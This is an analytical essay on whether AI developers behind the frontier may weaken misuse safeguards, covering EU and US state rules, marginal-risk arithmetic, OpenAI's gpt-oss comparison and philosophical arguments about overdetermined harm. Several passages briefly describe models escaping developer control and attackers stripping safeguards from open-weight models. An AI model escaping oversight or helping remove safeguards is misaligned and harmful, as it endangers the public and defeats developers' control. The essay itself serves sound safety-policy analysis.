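Commitment 5, which covers safeguards against misuse, has no exemption like the security one for models that others have overtaken. Neither does Commitment 4, under which providers decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. That the drafters wrote this exemption only for security suggests they left it out elsewhere on purpose. They also required providers to define tiers of risk mainly by what a model can do, which doesn't depend on rivals. On this reading, a follower needs the same misuse safeguards as a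 leader did at the same level of capability.

But the safeguards a provider needs depend on whether it finds the risks "stemming from the model" acceptable, and the Code doesn't specify a baseline for that decision. Providers must estimate the probability and severity of harm. The Code suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market as one way to gather information for this, and providers must consider the information they gather when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The Code's description of cyber risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A follower could argue that GLM-5.3 had already lowered those barriers and that its own model would hardly lower them further.

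The stricter reading is probably better. A provider can use evidence about rivals to improve its estimate of the risk, but if that evidence alone could excuse weak safeguards, the drafters would have had little reason to confine the exemption to security. The Code also refers to the precautionary principle where evidence about systemic risks is poor. Still, providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and only have to justify them to the AI Office. If the Office accepted the follower's argument, the follower could weaken its misuse safeguards without meeting any of the conditions for similar-model relief.

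### Computation and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier tier for "large frontier developers".

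The California and New York laws both cover a developer once it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. New York originally also required the computation to have cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers later dropped that test and adopted California's definition. Both laws count a developer as large if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In New York, this revenue test replaced one based on computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

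A follower that keeps training larger models will eventually pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, however far ahead the leader is by then, but it may never pass the threshold of $500 million in revenue. A startup could match the leader's model while earning $200 million and stay in the lighter tier. A company that earns billions from advertising or cloud computing would be in the heavier tier with a far weaker model, if that model had passed the compute threshold.

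A follower can also match an older model without passing the compute threshold. Suppose a leader trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and better methods now need only a third as many (both figures are invented). A follower could then match that model with about 7 × 10^25 operations, and California wouldn't count it as a frontier developer. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem. In a finding reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), it recognised that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

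SB 53 makes a limited allowance for information that people can find elsewhere. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which a California Assembly committee's analysis describes as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to severe harm, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It excludes risk from information that people can already get in much the same form, provided the source isn't a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to another model such as GLM-5.3. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model carries out cyberattacks itself. New York copied much of California's text, so the same exclusion probably applies there.

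Neither state prescribes particular safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a company's framework describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it secures unreleased weights. A large developer then has to follow the framework it has published, which gives the company clauses some legal weight. If a company's published framework allowed it to lower safeguards when a rival lacked them, it could probably do so without breaking the framework, as long as it met any conditions attached to that clause. OpenAI's promise to announce any such adjustment could then become enforceable if its clause is part of the framework it publishes under state law.

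### A follower that is a year behind

Suppose two companies finish new models in December 2026 that match the best models of December 2025. One is a startup that earned $200 million last year and used 7 × 10^25 operations to train its model. The other is a large company that earned $5 billion and used 2 × 10^26. Both offer their models in the EU, California and New York, and neither has published its weights.

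| Regime | Startup | Large company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is behind the frontier | Same, with more computation to explain away |
| EU Code, if the Commission rejects the argument | Full risk assessment, misuse safeguards and outside evaluation; no security duty if a downloadable model is better | Same |
| California's SB 53 | No duties | Must publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports and report incidents |
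| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No duties | Much the same as in California |

In the EU, both companies have a reasonable case for leaving the systemic-risk class, since models like Mythos 5 have moved the frontier a long way in a year. If the Commission accepts that case, neither company will have any systemic-risk duties, even if its model lacks effective safeguards. If the Commission refuses, the Code's relief for similar models probably won't help them, because their own earlier models are presumably weaker and they can't inspect the leader's. They might still qualify for the security exemption, because GLM-5.3 comes close to the hacking skills that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and is probably better in that area than any model from December 2025. They would have to check whether GLM-5.3 is also better in other dangerous areas, such as biology.

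The American results depend much more on the companies than on their models. If the startup had trained less efficiently, using 2 × 10^26 operations for a model that was no more dangerous, it would have become a frontier developer in both states. It would then have had some reporting duties, but no duty to publish a framework.

If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, the duties in California and New York would be the same. In the EU, both companies might lose their exemption from protecting their models against theft. Their duties on misuse would change only if the AI Office let them consider a rival's model when assessing their own risks.

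## Why might a follower's safeguards prevent little harm?

The case for lighter duties depends on what attackers do when a follower's model refuses to help them. Some may give up, while others will look for a model that doesn't refuse.

### The substitution argument

The argument for lighter duties runs like this:

1. Some people want to use AI to cause serious harm, and a follower's safeguards would stop many of them from using the follower's model.
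2. Another model with the same dangerous capabilities is already available without safeguards.
3. Most of the people the follower turns away will use that model instead, and they will be about as likely to succeed.
4. The follower's safeguards therefore prevent few attacks.
5. Safeguards have real costs, and nobody should have to pay a large cost to prevent very little harm.

Someone can accept all five steps and still think AI hacking is extremely dangerous. The argument doesn't excuse the company that first released the capability without safeguards, because attackers had nothing to switch to at the time. It also covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents or loss of control.

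There is little evidence about the costs in step 5. Williams and colleagues call safeguards "costly and time-consuming" but give no figures, and they add that a reputation for safety can win a company customers and staff. The burden may be much greater for an open-weight developer. Users can strip most safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so the surest protection is to keep the weights private, but then the public loses the benefits of an open model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes some of those benefits: security teams can search for vulnerabilities on their own computers, organisations can keep sensitive data on their premises, and researchers can study how the model works inside.

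But the availability of rival models reduces these benefits too. If criminals can download a rival's model, so can security teams and researchers, and another similar model adds little for them unless it is cheaper, safer or better at something they need. A fair comparison would weigh the small added risk against the small added benefit. Developers who make the argument tend instead to compare the risks of their own model alone with the benefits of open models in general.

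Three months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They accept the core claim that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". They would require the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for models that match them, and lighter measures for models well below them.

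That scheme's weak point is its comparison with closed models. If the best closed models have working safeguards, an open model well behind them can still be the most dangerous one that anyone can use freely. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at hacking, but it still gave criminals something they didn't have. Elsewhere in the framework, Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer loses control after release. A developer would have to decide which of these two recommendations matters more.

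### How the idea entered the debate over open models

The marginal-risk approach became prominent in the debate over whether companies should publish model weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) objected that studies warning about open models often failed to compare them with what people already had. For example, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but people can also find such information on the internet.

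They proposed that anyone assessing a kind of misuse should work through six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

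The paper checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. It noted that those six might still be right, but on their own they didn't show that open models had increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let people make such images of a specific person without special skill, sometimes on a laptop or phone.

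The second finding depends heavily on the baseline. Open image models added a lot of risk compared with Photoshop. But Kapoor and colleagues expected people to keep misusing the models already released even if future ones had robust safeguards. A company releasing another image model in 2024 could have cited that to argue that its safeguards would achieve little.

The finding about software flaws relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Neither assumption looked safe after Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so the finding is now less reliable. Any finding of low marginal risk needs to be dated, because newer models can make it outdated.

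Kapoor and colleagues did not propose their method as a complete rule for release decisions. They wrote that it can't weigh risks against benefits or cover harms that nobody has foreseen. Bengio and colleagues are similarly cautious in the *International AI Safety Report*, where they describe marginal risk as "one approach" to judging open-weight models, say it is complex in practice, and warn that small increases in risk can add up. The report mentions both special requirements and special exemptions for open-weight models but doesn't choose between them, because it makes no policy recommendations.

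### The argument in numbers

A simple formula shows how much depends on what attackers already have:

> added harm = attempts × chance of success × rise in the share of attackers who can reach an unprotected model

"Attempts" means the number of attacks people would try each year with such a model. "Chance of success" is the chance that an attempt works if the attacker has such a model. The last term is the percentage of attackers who could get and use an unprotected model after the follower's release, minus the percentage who could do so before it. The result is the expected number of extra successful attacks per year.

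The two cases below use invented numbers. Both assume that attackers make 10 attempts a year, and that each attempt has a 2% chance of success if the attacker has an unprotected model and no chance otherwise.

| Before the follower's release | Share with access before | Share with access after | Expected successes per year, before | Expected successes per year, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
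| The capability is already available without safeguards | 60% | 80% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| The capability exists only behind working safeguards | 0% | 70% | 0 | 0.14 |

In the first case, a rival's unprotected model is already out, and 60% of attackers can use it. The other 40% haven't heard of it, can't get hold of it or can't run it. When the follower releases a model without effective safeguards, the share rises to 80%. Expected successful attacks rise from 10 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.12 a year to 10 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the release adds 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years.

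In the second case, nobody could use the capability without safeguards before the release. The release adds 0.14 successful attacks a year, or about one every seven years. That is three and a half times the harm added in the first case, even though the attackers are equally skilled and the total risk is slightly lower. Z.ai's position in August 2026 was closer to the second case, and the imagined company that releases a similar model in October is closer to the first.

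Most of the increase in risk therefore comes when the first unprotected model appears. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* similarly argues that the first developer of AI that could escape control adds far more risk than the third.

Whether 0.04 attacks a year is "little harm" depends on how much damage each attack does. If each successful attack would cause £1 billion of damage, the follower's release adds £40 million of expected damage a year, which could justify even an expensive safeguard. The substitution argument shows that a safeguard prevents less harm than it otherwise would, but it doesn't establish whether the safeguard is worth its price.

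### Will attackers really switch?

The formula keeps the number of attempts and the chance of success fixed, and the example assumes that 60% of attackers can already use the rival's model. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival. They call the first two questionable and the third unlikely, though a defender of lighter duties can respond to each of these judgments.

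#### Attackers know about the other model

A model without safeguards doesn't help someone who has never heard of it or doesn't realise what it can do. Williams and colleagues point out that such a person might use a better-known model, even a less capable one. Suppose someone asks a popular chatbot for help with a weapon, gets a refusal and gives up. If the chatbot's developer had removed that safeguard because an obscure model lacked it, the chatbot would have helped someone who would never have switched to the obscure model.

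A defender can reply that news of a dangerous model spreads quickly, and that people determined enough to carry out a serious attack will look for tools. GLM-5.3's own developer announced how good the model was at hacking.

This reply is more convincing for hacking than for biology. In an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) expect most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced groups that use AI to expand their operations. Such groups presumably keep track of new models. In biology, much of the worry is about novices, who are more likely to rely on the chatbot they already use.

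#### They can switch at little cost

Attackers who know about the other model may still find it hard to use. Williams and colleagues think that switching models is probably easy in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one can be fairly difficult. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the user needs only an account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has to find the computing power to run it. Tse and colleagues say that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups.

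Tse and colleagues themselves give the best reply, which is that only one group has to do the difficult work. Once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it and run it if they have a powerful enough computer. Companies that host open models for paying customers can reduce that hardware obstacle, but they may monitor what their customers do.

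Followers also add the most risk when their models are much easier to use than the alternatives. A model that only matches its rivals on tests, but runs on an ordinary laptop when they need a rack of specialised chips, could put a dangerous capability within reach of many more people. So could a model offered in a free app with hundreds of millions of users. Neither developer could fairly say it had only duplicated what was already available.

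#### They gain nothing from using both models

The formula does not hold if two unprotected models are more useful together than either is alone. Models have different strengths, so an attacker might plan an operation with one and write the code with another.

In the earlier example, suppose the 60% of attackers who could already use the rival's model can now use both models, and that this raises their chance of success from 2% to 3%. Another 20% can use only the follower's model and still succeed 2% of the time. Expected successes are then 10 × (0.6 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.02) = 0.22 a year. The follower has added 0.10 successful attacks a year instead of 0.04, and most of the increase comes from people who already had access to an unprotected model.

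A defender of weaker duties can answer that combining models helps an attacker only when the models have different strengths. If the follower's model is no better than the rival's at anything an attacker needs, adding it should help very little. But this argument would justify weaker duties for far fewer developers. Each would have to show that its model matches or trails a single unprotected model in every relevant skill, and few models trail another at everything. Overall scores, or a match in one area such as hacking, wouldn't be enough.

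#### What else has to hold

Williams and colleagues don't present their list as complete, and it also matters how long attackers can keep misusing the other model. If it is a closed model with weak filters, its developer can strengthen them, and a follower that had dropped its own safeguards would then be the easiest option for attackers. An open-weight model can't be recalled, so it is a much safer basis for arguing that a follower's safeguards prevent little harm.

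Some safeguards are useful even when attackers can switch to another model. A company that monitors its hosted model can learn how people are trying to misuse it. Tse and colleagues suggest using such evidence to infer how people misuse open-weight models. A defender of lighter duties could accept this and argue that followers should keep monitoring but be excused from other safeguards.

The argument is strongest when skilled attackers want a widely known open-weight model that is at least as good as the follower's at everything they need. It is weakest when the follower has a popular, easy-to-use product and the worry is about novice attackers.

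### Can a developer check its rival?

Even if all the conditions could hold, a company has to find out whether they do for its own model. Williams and colleagues divide this task into three steps: establishing that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk.

A company can go wrong at each step of judging how much risk its model adds to the risk from rivals' models. Rivals may exaggerate their published test results or use tests that aren't comparable. Companies often can't see a rival's safeguards, and even those they can see are hard to compare, because different methods may achieve the same protection. Companies don't seem to have rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work. Finally, they have to decide what counts as a "meaningful"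 increase in risk, which their policies don't settle.

These errors matter most when they run in the same direction. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, will conclude that it can safely do less. It also has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion. If a follower in the numerical example thinks 60% of attackers can already use a rival's model, but the rival's safeguards actually stop all of them, the follower will expect to add 0.04 successful attacks a year and will instead add 0.14.

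Companies also make the opposite mistake, keeping safeguards that achieve little because they wrongly believe a rival is well protected. That costs them money, while the first kind of mistake harms other people.

Verification is much easier when the rival's model is open-weight, because the company can download and test it, as Fasano and colleagues did with GLM-5.3. Developers could also agree to test each other's closed models, and Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have collaborated on evaluations. A rule that allowed comparisons only with open-weight models would avoid many of these problems, but the company would still have to estimate how many attackers can use the rival's model, which it can't determine by testing the model.

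### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI made a detailed comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, on 5 August 2025. It was a leader in closed models but hadn't released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and by 2025 Chinese developers had strong open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether attackers could modify the larger model to reach the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

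Wallace and colleagues tested both the ordinary larger model and a worst-case version of it. They compared the worst-case version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High. The biology results were mixed.

| Biology test | Worst-case gpt-oss compared with open models | Compared with o3 |
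| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting protocols that aren't online | Clearly better than all three | Worse |
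| Average of four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About equal |

In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below or about level with o3, a closed model OpenAI considered safe enough. In the hardest exercises, which simulated attacks on a computer network, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues didn't run the cyber tests on rival open models, so the results don't show how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download.

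OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, and that the marginal risk was small. The results contributed to its decision to release the weights. Its Safety Advisory Group also found that even the worst-case version didn't reach High in either area.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for the worst case only in their own model, so they probably underestimated what attackers could get from the rival models. gpt-oss's lead over those models may therefore have been smaller than it looked, which makes the conclusion about marginal risk more cautious. They also acknowledge problems whose effect on the conclusion is unclear. Some results were noisy, most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and the researchers may not have found the most gpt-oss could do.

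They also treated test scores as the only thing that affects marginal risk, while acknowledging that models can differ in how easy they are to run or modify. OpenAI designed the larger gpt-oss model to fit on a single high-end chip and the smaller one to run with 16 gigabytes of memory. If this let more people run a capable model, the release could have added risk even without a higher score. The study therefore provides considerable evidence about the chance of success in the formula, but almost none about the share of attackers who gain access.

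METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR counted eight. METR didn't judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them.

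Without the criteria, outsiders also can't check whether a rival's model has crossed the threshold at which OpenAI's clause about rivals lets the company adjust its own safeguards.

gpt-oss is a real use of marginal risk in a release decision, but an easy case for the substitution argument. OpenAI judged the model to be below its threshold in absolute terms, so it could have justified the release without mentioning any rival. It also didn't use the comparison to drop safeguards, since it trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests and filtered hazardous biology from the training data.

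The argument would matter much more for a model above the threshold. In October 2026, a developer could find that a new open-weight model added little hacking capability beyond GLM-5.3's, even if the new model was far more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested in 2025. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and urged open-weight developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small increases doesn't bring open models to High or Critical.

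## Does each careless developer add risk, and is "others do it too" an excuse?

The substitution argument applies only to misuse, but many harms from AI involve no attacker. A chatbot may give someone dangerous medical advice, or a model may act against its developer's wishes. The victims are no better off because a rival's model is just as bad.

### Harms that grow with each careless developer

Williams and colleagues expect accidents to become more common as more people use unsafe models. Their examples include bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and damage to users' mental health. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that a flaw seriously harms one user in a million each year. A rival with 200 million users then harms 200 people a year, and a follower with the same flaw and 50 million users harms another 50. If the follower fixes the flaw, it spares those 50 people whatever the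 rival does.

Accidents differ from misuse because the victims aren't looking for the harm. A criminal who gets a refusal may try another model, but someone who gets sound medical advice from the follower's chatbot has no reason to look for worse advice elsewhere. The follower's safeguard therefore prevents nearly all the harm it appears to prevent. But a person determined to get help with suicide might switch models as a criminal would, and a safeguard that annoys users could drive some of them to the careless rival.

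A follower could also argue that its launch adds no accidents because its customers would otherwise be using the rival's equally flawed product. Even if that is true, it defends only the launch and not the failure to fix the flaw, because fixing it would make the same customers safer. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

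The risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own in ways its developer can't stop, depends more on the number of separate systems than on the number of users. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second model like it could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes an event is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. With ten such models it is about 9.6%, so each new model adds almost as much risk as the first one did.

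Two escaped models might be more than twice as dangerous as one, because they could exchange code and strategies. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility, but nobody has measured it.

Assuming independence probably makes the total too high. Developers use similar techniques, so their models may share flaws. Suppose half of each developer's 1% risk comes from a flaw in a method they both use, which would make both models fail together. The total risk is then about 1.5% instead of 1.99%. If all of the risk came from the shared flaw, the total would stay at 1%, and the second developer would not make a disaster more likely, though two models out of control could still do more damage than one.

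### When a disaster is likely anyway

A second developer also adds less risk if the first is already very dangerous. In a LessWrong discussion of marginal risk, one commenter imagined three developers, each independently 80% likely to build an AI system capable of killing everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of aligning its system, which here means making it safe enough not to kill everyone. The first developer to build such a system settles the outcome, because an aligned system would stop dangerous ones from appearing later.

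With two developers, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. In 90% of those cases the first system isn't aligned, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.96 × 0.9 = 86.4%. The same calculation gives the rows for one and three developers.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
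| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer is as reckless as the first but adds a twenty-fifth as much risk, because the first two will probably cause the catastrophe even without the third. This is close to what philosophers call overdetermination, where a harm has more causes than are needed to produce it.

The commenter was correcting the post's author, who had reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk is roughly a third to a tenth of the total. A third of 89.28% would be almost 30 points. The author accepted the correction but noted that simple division is more accurate when the risks are smaller. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system instead of 80%, the third developer would add 0.88 points, almost the same as the first. A company can use this calculation to show that its contribution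 is small only if it believes disaster is close to certain.

Another problem with using this calculation to defend weak safeguards is that it compares having a careless third developer with having no third developer, whereas a rule about safeguards has to compare a careless third developer with a careful one. Suppose the third developer had a 50% chance of aligning its system instead of 10%. It would be first in a third of the cases where anyone succeeds, so the chance of catastrophe would fall from 89.28% to about 76%. Whether it was careful would therefore affect the risk far more than whether it took part. The risk would also be lower than with two careless developers alone, which is roughly how some safety-minded companies justify taking part. A real follower is less likely to succeed first. If its chance of doing so were only 5%, the same improvement in alignment would reduce the risk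 by two percentage points.

As the commenter acknowledged, the calculation also leaves out coordination and the greater chance that someone will defect when more parties are involved. If two developers had a 50% chance of agreeing to stop, and a third competitor cut this to 20%, the chance of catastrophe would be 43.2% with two developers (0.5 × 86.4%) and 71.4% with three (0.8 × 89.28%). These chances of agreement are invented, but they show how a developer that directly adds less than three percentage points of risk could add 28 by making an agreement harder to reach.

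The post's author replied that perhaps no one would want to pursue a project this dangerous. A developer facing such odds would presumably prefer to stop as long as the others did too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, where the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Whether developers face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how dangerous they believe their own projects are, and a company that thinks the risk is 1% may well see a prisoner's dilemma.

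### If the harm would happen anyway, is it wrong to take part?

The same LessWrong post compares AI developers to careless virus laboratories. One laboratory's security is so poor that each month it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic, and it then learns that another laboratory is equally careless. According to the post, the second laboratory's carelessness obviously doesn't make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

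That seems right, but the arithmetic is enough to explain why. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic, and two have a 21.4% chance between them. Each adds nearly its full share of the danger, so the analogy works well for accidents and loss of control. It doesn't address a follower's argument that attackers can already download an equally good model. Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity do occasionally reason this way. They may judge that one more laboratory adds relatively little risk by working with a virus that several others already hold, but would add more by working with a new pathogen. However, biosecurity research is under strict regulatory oversight, and AI development is not.

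The philosophically difficult case is an act that really changes nothing. For example, someone offered a job developing chemical weapons might reason that another chemist will take it if they refuse. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) thought this kind of argument very hard to challenge for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

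According to Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover himself thought that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that people believe they are in this position far more often than they are. In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where each of 100 people has a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Together they eat everyone's lunch, and each has taken as much as if he had stolen one whole plate. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, even though no villager would notice the loss of a single bean.

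The accidents described above are much like the beans. A follower that harms 50 people a year can't dismiss that harm because the industry harms thousands. Enabling misuse when a perfect substitute exists is more like voting in an election where one candidate already has such a huge majority that another vote changes nothing. Glover also worried that if everyone believed harmful acts are fine when they make no difference, people would use bad arguments to justify terrible behaviour. That worry applies with some force to a company estimating the effect of its own product.

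### Parfit's two answers

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, at first thought that an act can be wrong even if it has no effect of its own. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither killer made the victim any worse off, given what the other did. It would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly, so Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

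This needs a limit, or it would implicate people who had nothing to do with the killing. Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If two companies carelessly release equally dangerous models, and an attacker would use either, the attack is avoidable only if both companies protect their models. Both therefore belong to the group, and neither is excused by the other's carelessness.

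Another of Parfit's cases gives followers a better defence. One person gives a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person, knowing this, saves someone else's life by an act that also kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. The second person would not have done this if the first hadn't poisoned the man, so the poisoner alone could have prevented the death and is the only member of the group. A follower that would have kept its safeguards if its rival had done the same is in a similar position, and on Parfit's test the responsibility for the resulting attacks would fall on the rival. OpenAI's clause about rivals is conditional in this way, but a company that would have cut its safeguards anyway can't use this defence. Even a follower that can use it has a weaker case than the second person, who saved a life, because dropping a safeguard may only save money.

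Four years later, in an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) still held that the two killers acted wrongly together, but no longer that each act was wrong when judged by its actual effects alone. Blame depends instead on what each person had reason to believe. A gunman who didn't know about the other shot is to blame because he had every reason to think he was shortening a life.

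People who know about each other can still have a reason to hold back. Parfit argued that we should join others in doing the right thing if there is the slightest chance that enough of them will do it and joining them requires no sacrifice. He recognised that the question is more complicated when it does require one, and safeguards cost money. Suppose two companies offer equally capable closed models. A safeguard costing each company £2 million would prevent £100 million of harm if both adopted it, but none if only one did, because every attacker would switch to the other model. For either company, the safeguard is worth its cost if there is more than a 2% chance that the other will adopt it too.

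On Parfit's later view, "others do it too" works as an excuse only if the developer is nearly certain what its rivals will do. A follower can be that certain about a downloadable model like GLM-5.3, but rarely about a closed one.

### The best defence of the follower

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland take the sceptical view seriously in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*. In their thought experiment, 51 people shovel waste from their gardens into a lake, and the water rises and drowns Robinson, who lives on an island. Waste from 50 people would have been enough to drown him, so he would have died even if Tom, one of the 51, had stayed at home. Everyone involved knows this.

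A sceptic says Tom did nothing wrong, because he gained something and left Robinson no worse off. Most people feel that he did something wrong, but the sceptic can attribute that feeling to ordinary experience. We associate dumping waste with the harm it usually does, and in real life we are hardly ever certain that an act will make no difference. If that is where the feeling comes from, it is weak evidence about a case in which Tom is certain.

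The sceptic's case is stronger still if the developer can do something better with the money. Parfit himself argued that if four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, a fifth should go and save ten others instead of joining in for a share of the credit. By the same reasoning, a follower that is sure its misuse filter would stop nobody should spend the money on something that protects people, such as finding and fixing the software flaws that attackers would exploit. The blog post *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) goes further, calling it "sensible" to be lax when everyone else is certain to cause the harm regardless, since the fault then lies with the others.

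Barry and Øverland think scepticism is a powerful position and don't try to refute it, but they identify an awkward consequence. Suppose someone could still save Robinson, but doing so would place a considerable burden on the people who shovelled the waste. It seems fair for Tom to bear more of that burden than a passer-by, which is hard to explain if he had no duty to refrain from shovelling. Similarly, if a government had to pay for emergency defences against AI-enabled attacks, many people would want the developers of unprotected models, including those that entered the market late, to contribute more than other companies.

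Timing matters too. In another version of the story, Tom shovels his waste only after Robinson has drowned, and it's hard to see why he shouldn't. A follower's position is different, even if the dangerous capability was out before its own model. The harm comes from attacks, and most of the attacks people could carry out with these models haven't happened yet. Some of them may depend on which models are available next year.

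*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* also suggests a test for separating good uses of the excuse from bad ones. A moral principle is suspect if correctly following it leads a group of people to cause a result they all reject. A conscientious company whose rivals will never change passes this test, because its principle doesn't cause the bad result. Four companies that each drop a safeguard because the other three lack it fail, even though each is right about its own marginal risk, because together they could have prevented the harm. "Others do it too" is therefore a much better excuse when the others are beyond the company's influence than when they are relying on the same excuse.

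The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's appeal to groups of acts and argues that what matters in these cases is people's intentions. A developer that weakens a filter to save money doesn't intend anyone to launch an attack, so on this view it is less like the two gunmen than it first appears.

### How courts treat harm with more than one sufficient cause

Tort law, which decides when someone must pay for harm they wrongfully caused, has dealt with this problem for over a century. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Doull v. Foster* (2021) shows how strict the test can be. A nurse practitioner carelessly failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, and the patient later died of complications. A defence expert testified that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed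 the outcome. The jury found the nurse negligent but decided she hadn't caused the death, so she owed nothing, and the court upheld the verdict.

In an ordinary negligence case, "it would have happened anyway" is a complete defence. A developer behind the frontier would want to use this defence when an attacker could have used another model.

The but-for test produces absurd results when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis*, a 1920 Minnesota case, sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The other fire would have done all the damage by itself, but the court still treated the railway as a cause (Kohn 2022, *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*). If two careless people had each started one of the fires, a strict but-for test would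 have let both off, because each could say that the other's fire would have burned the property anyway.

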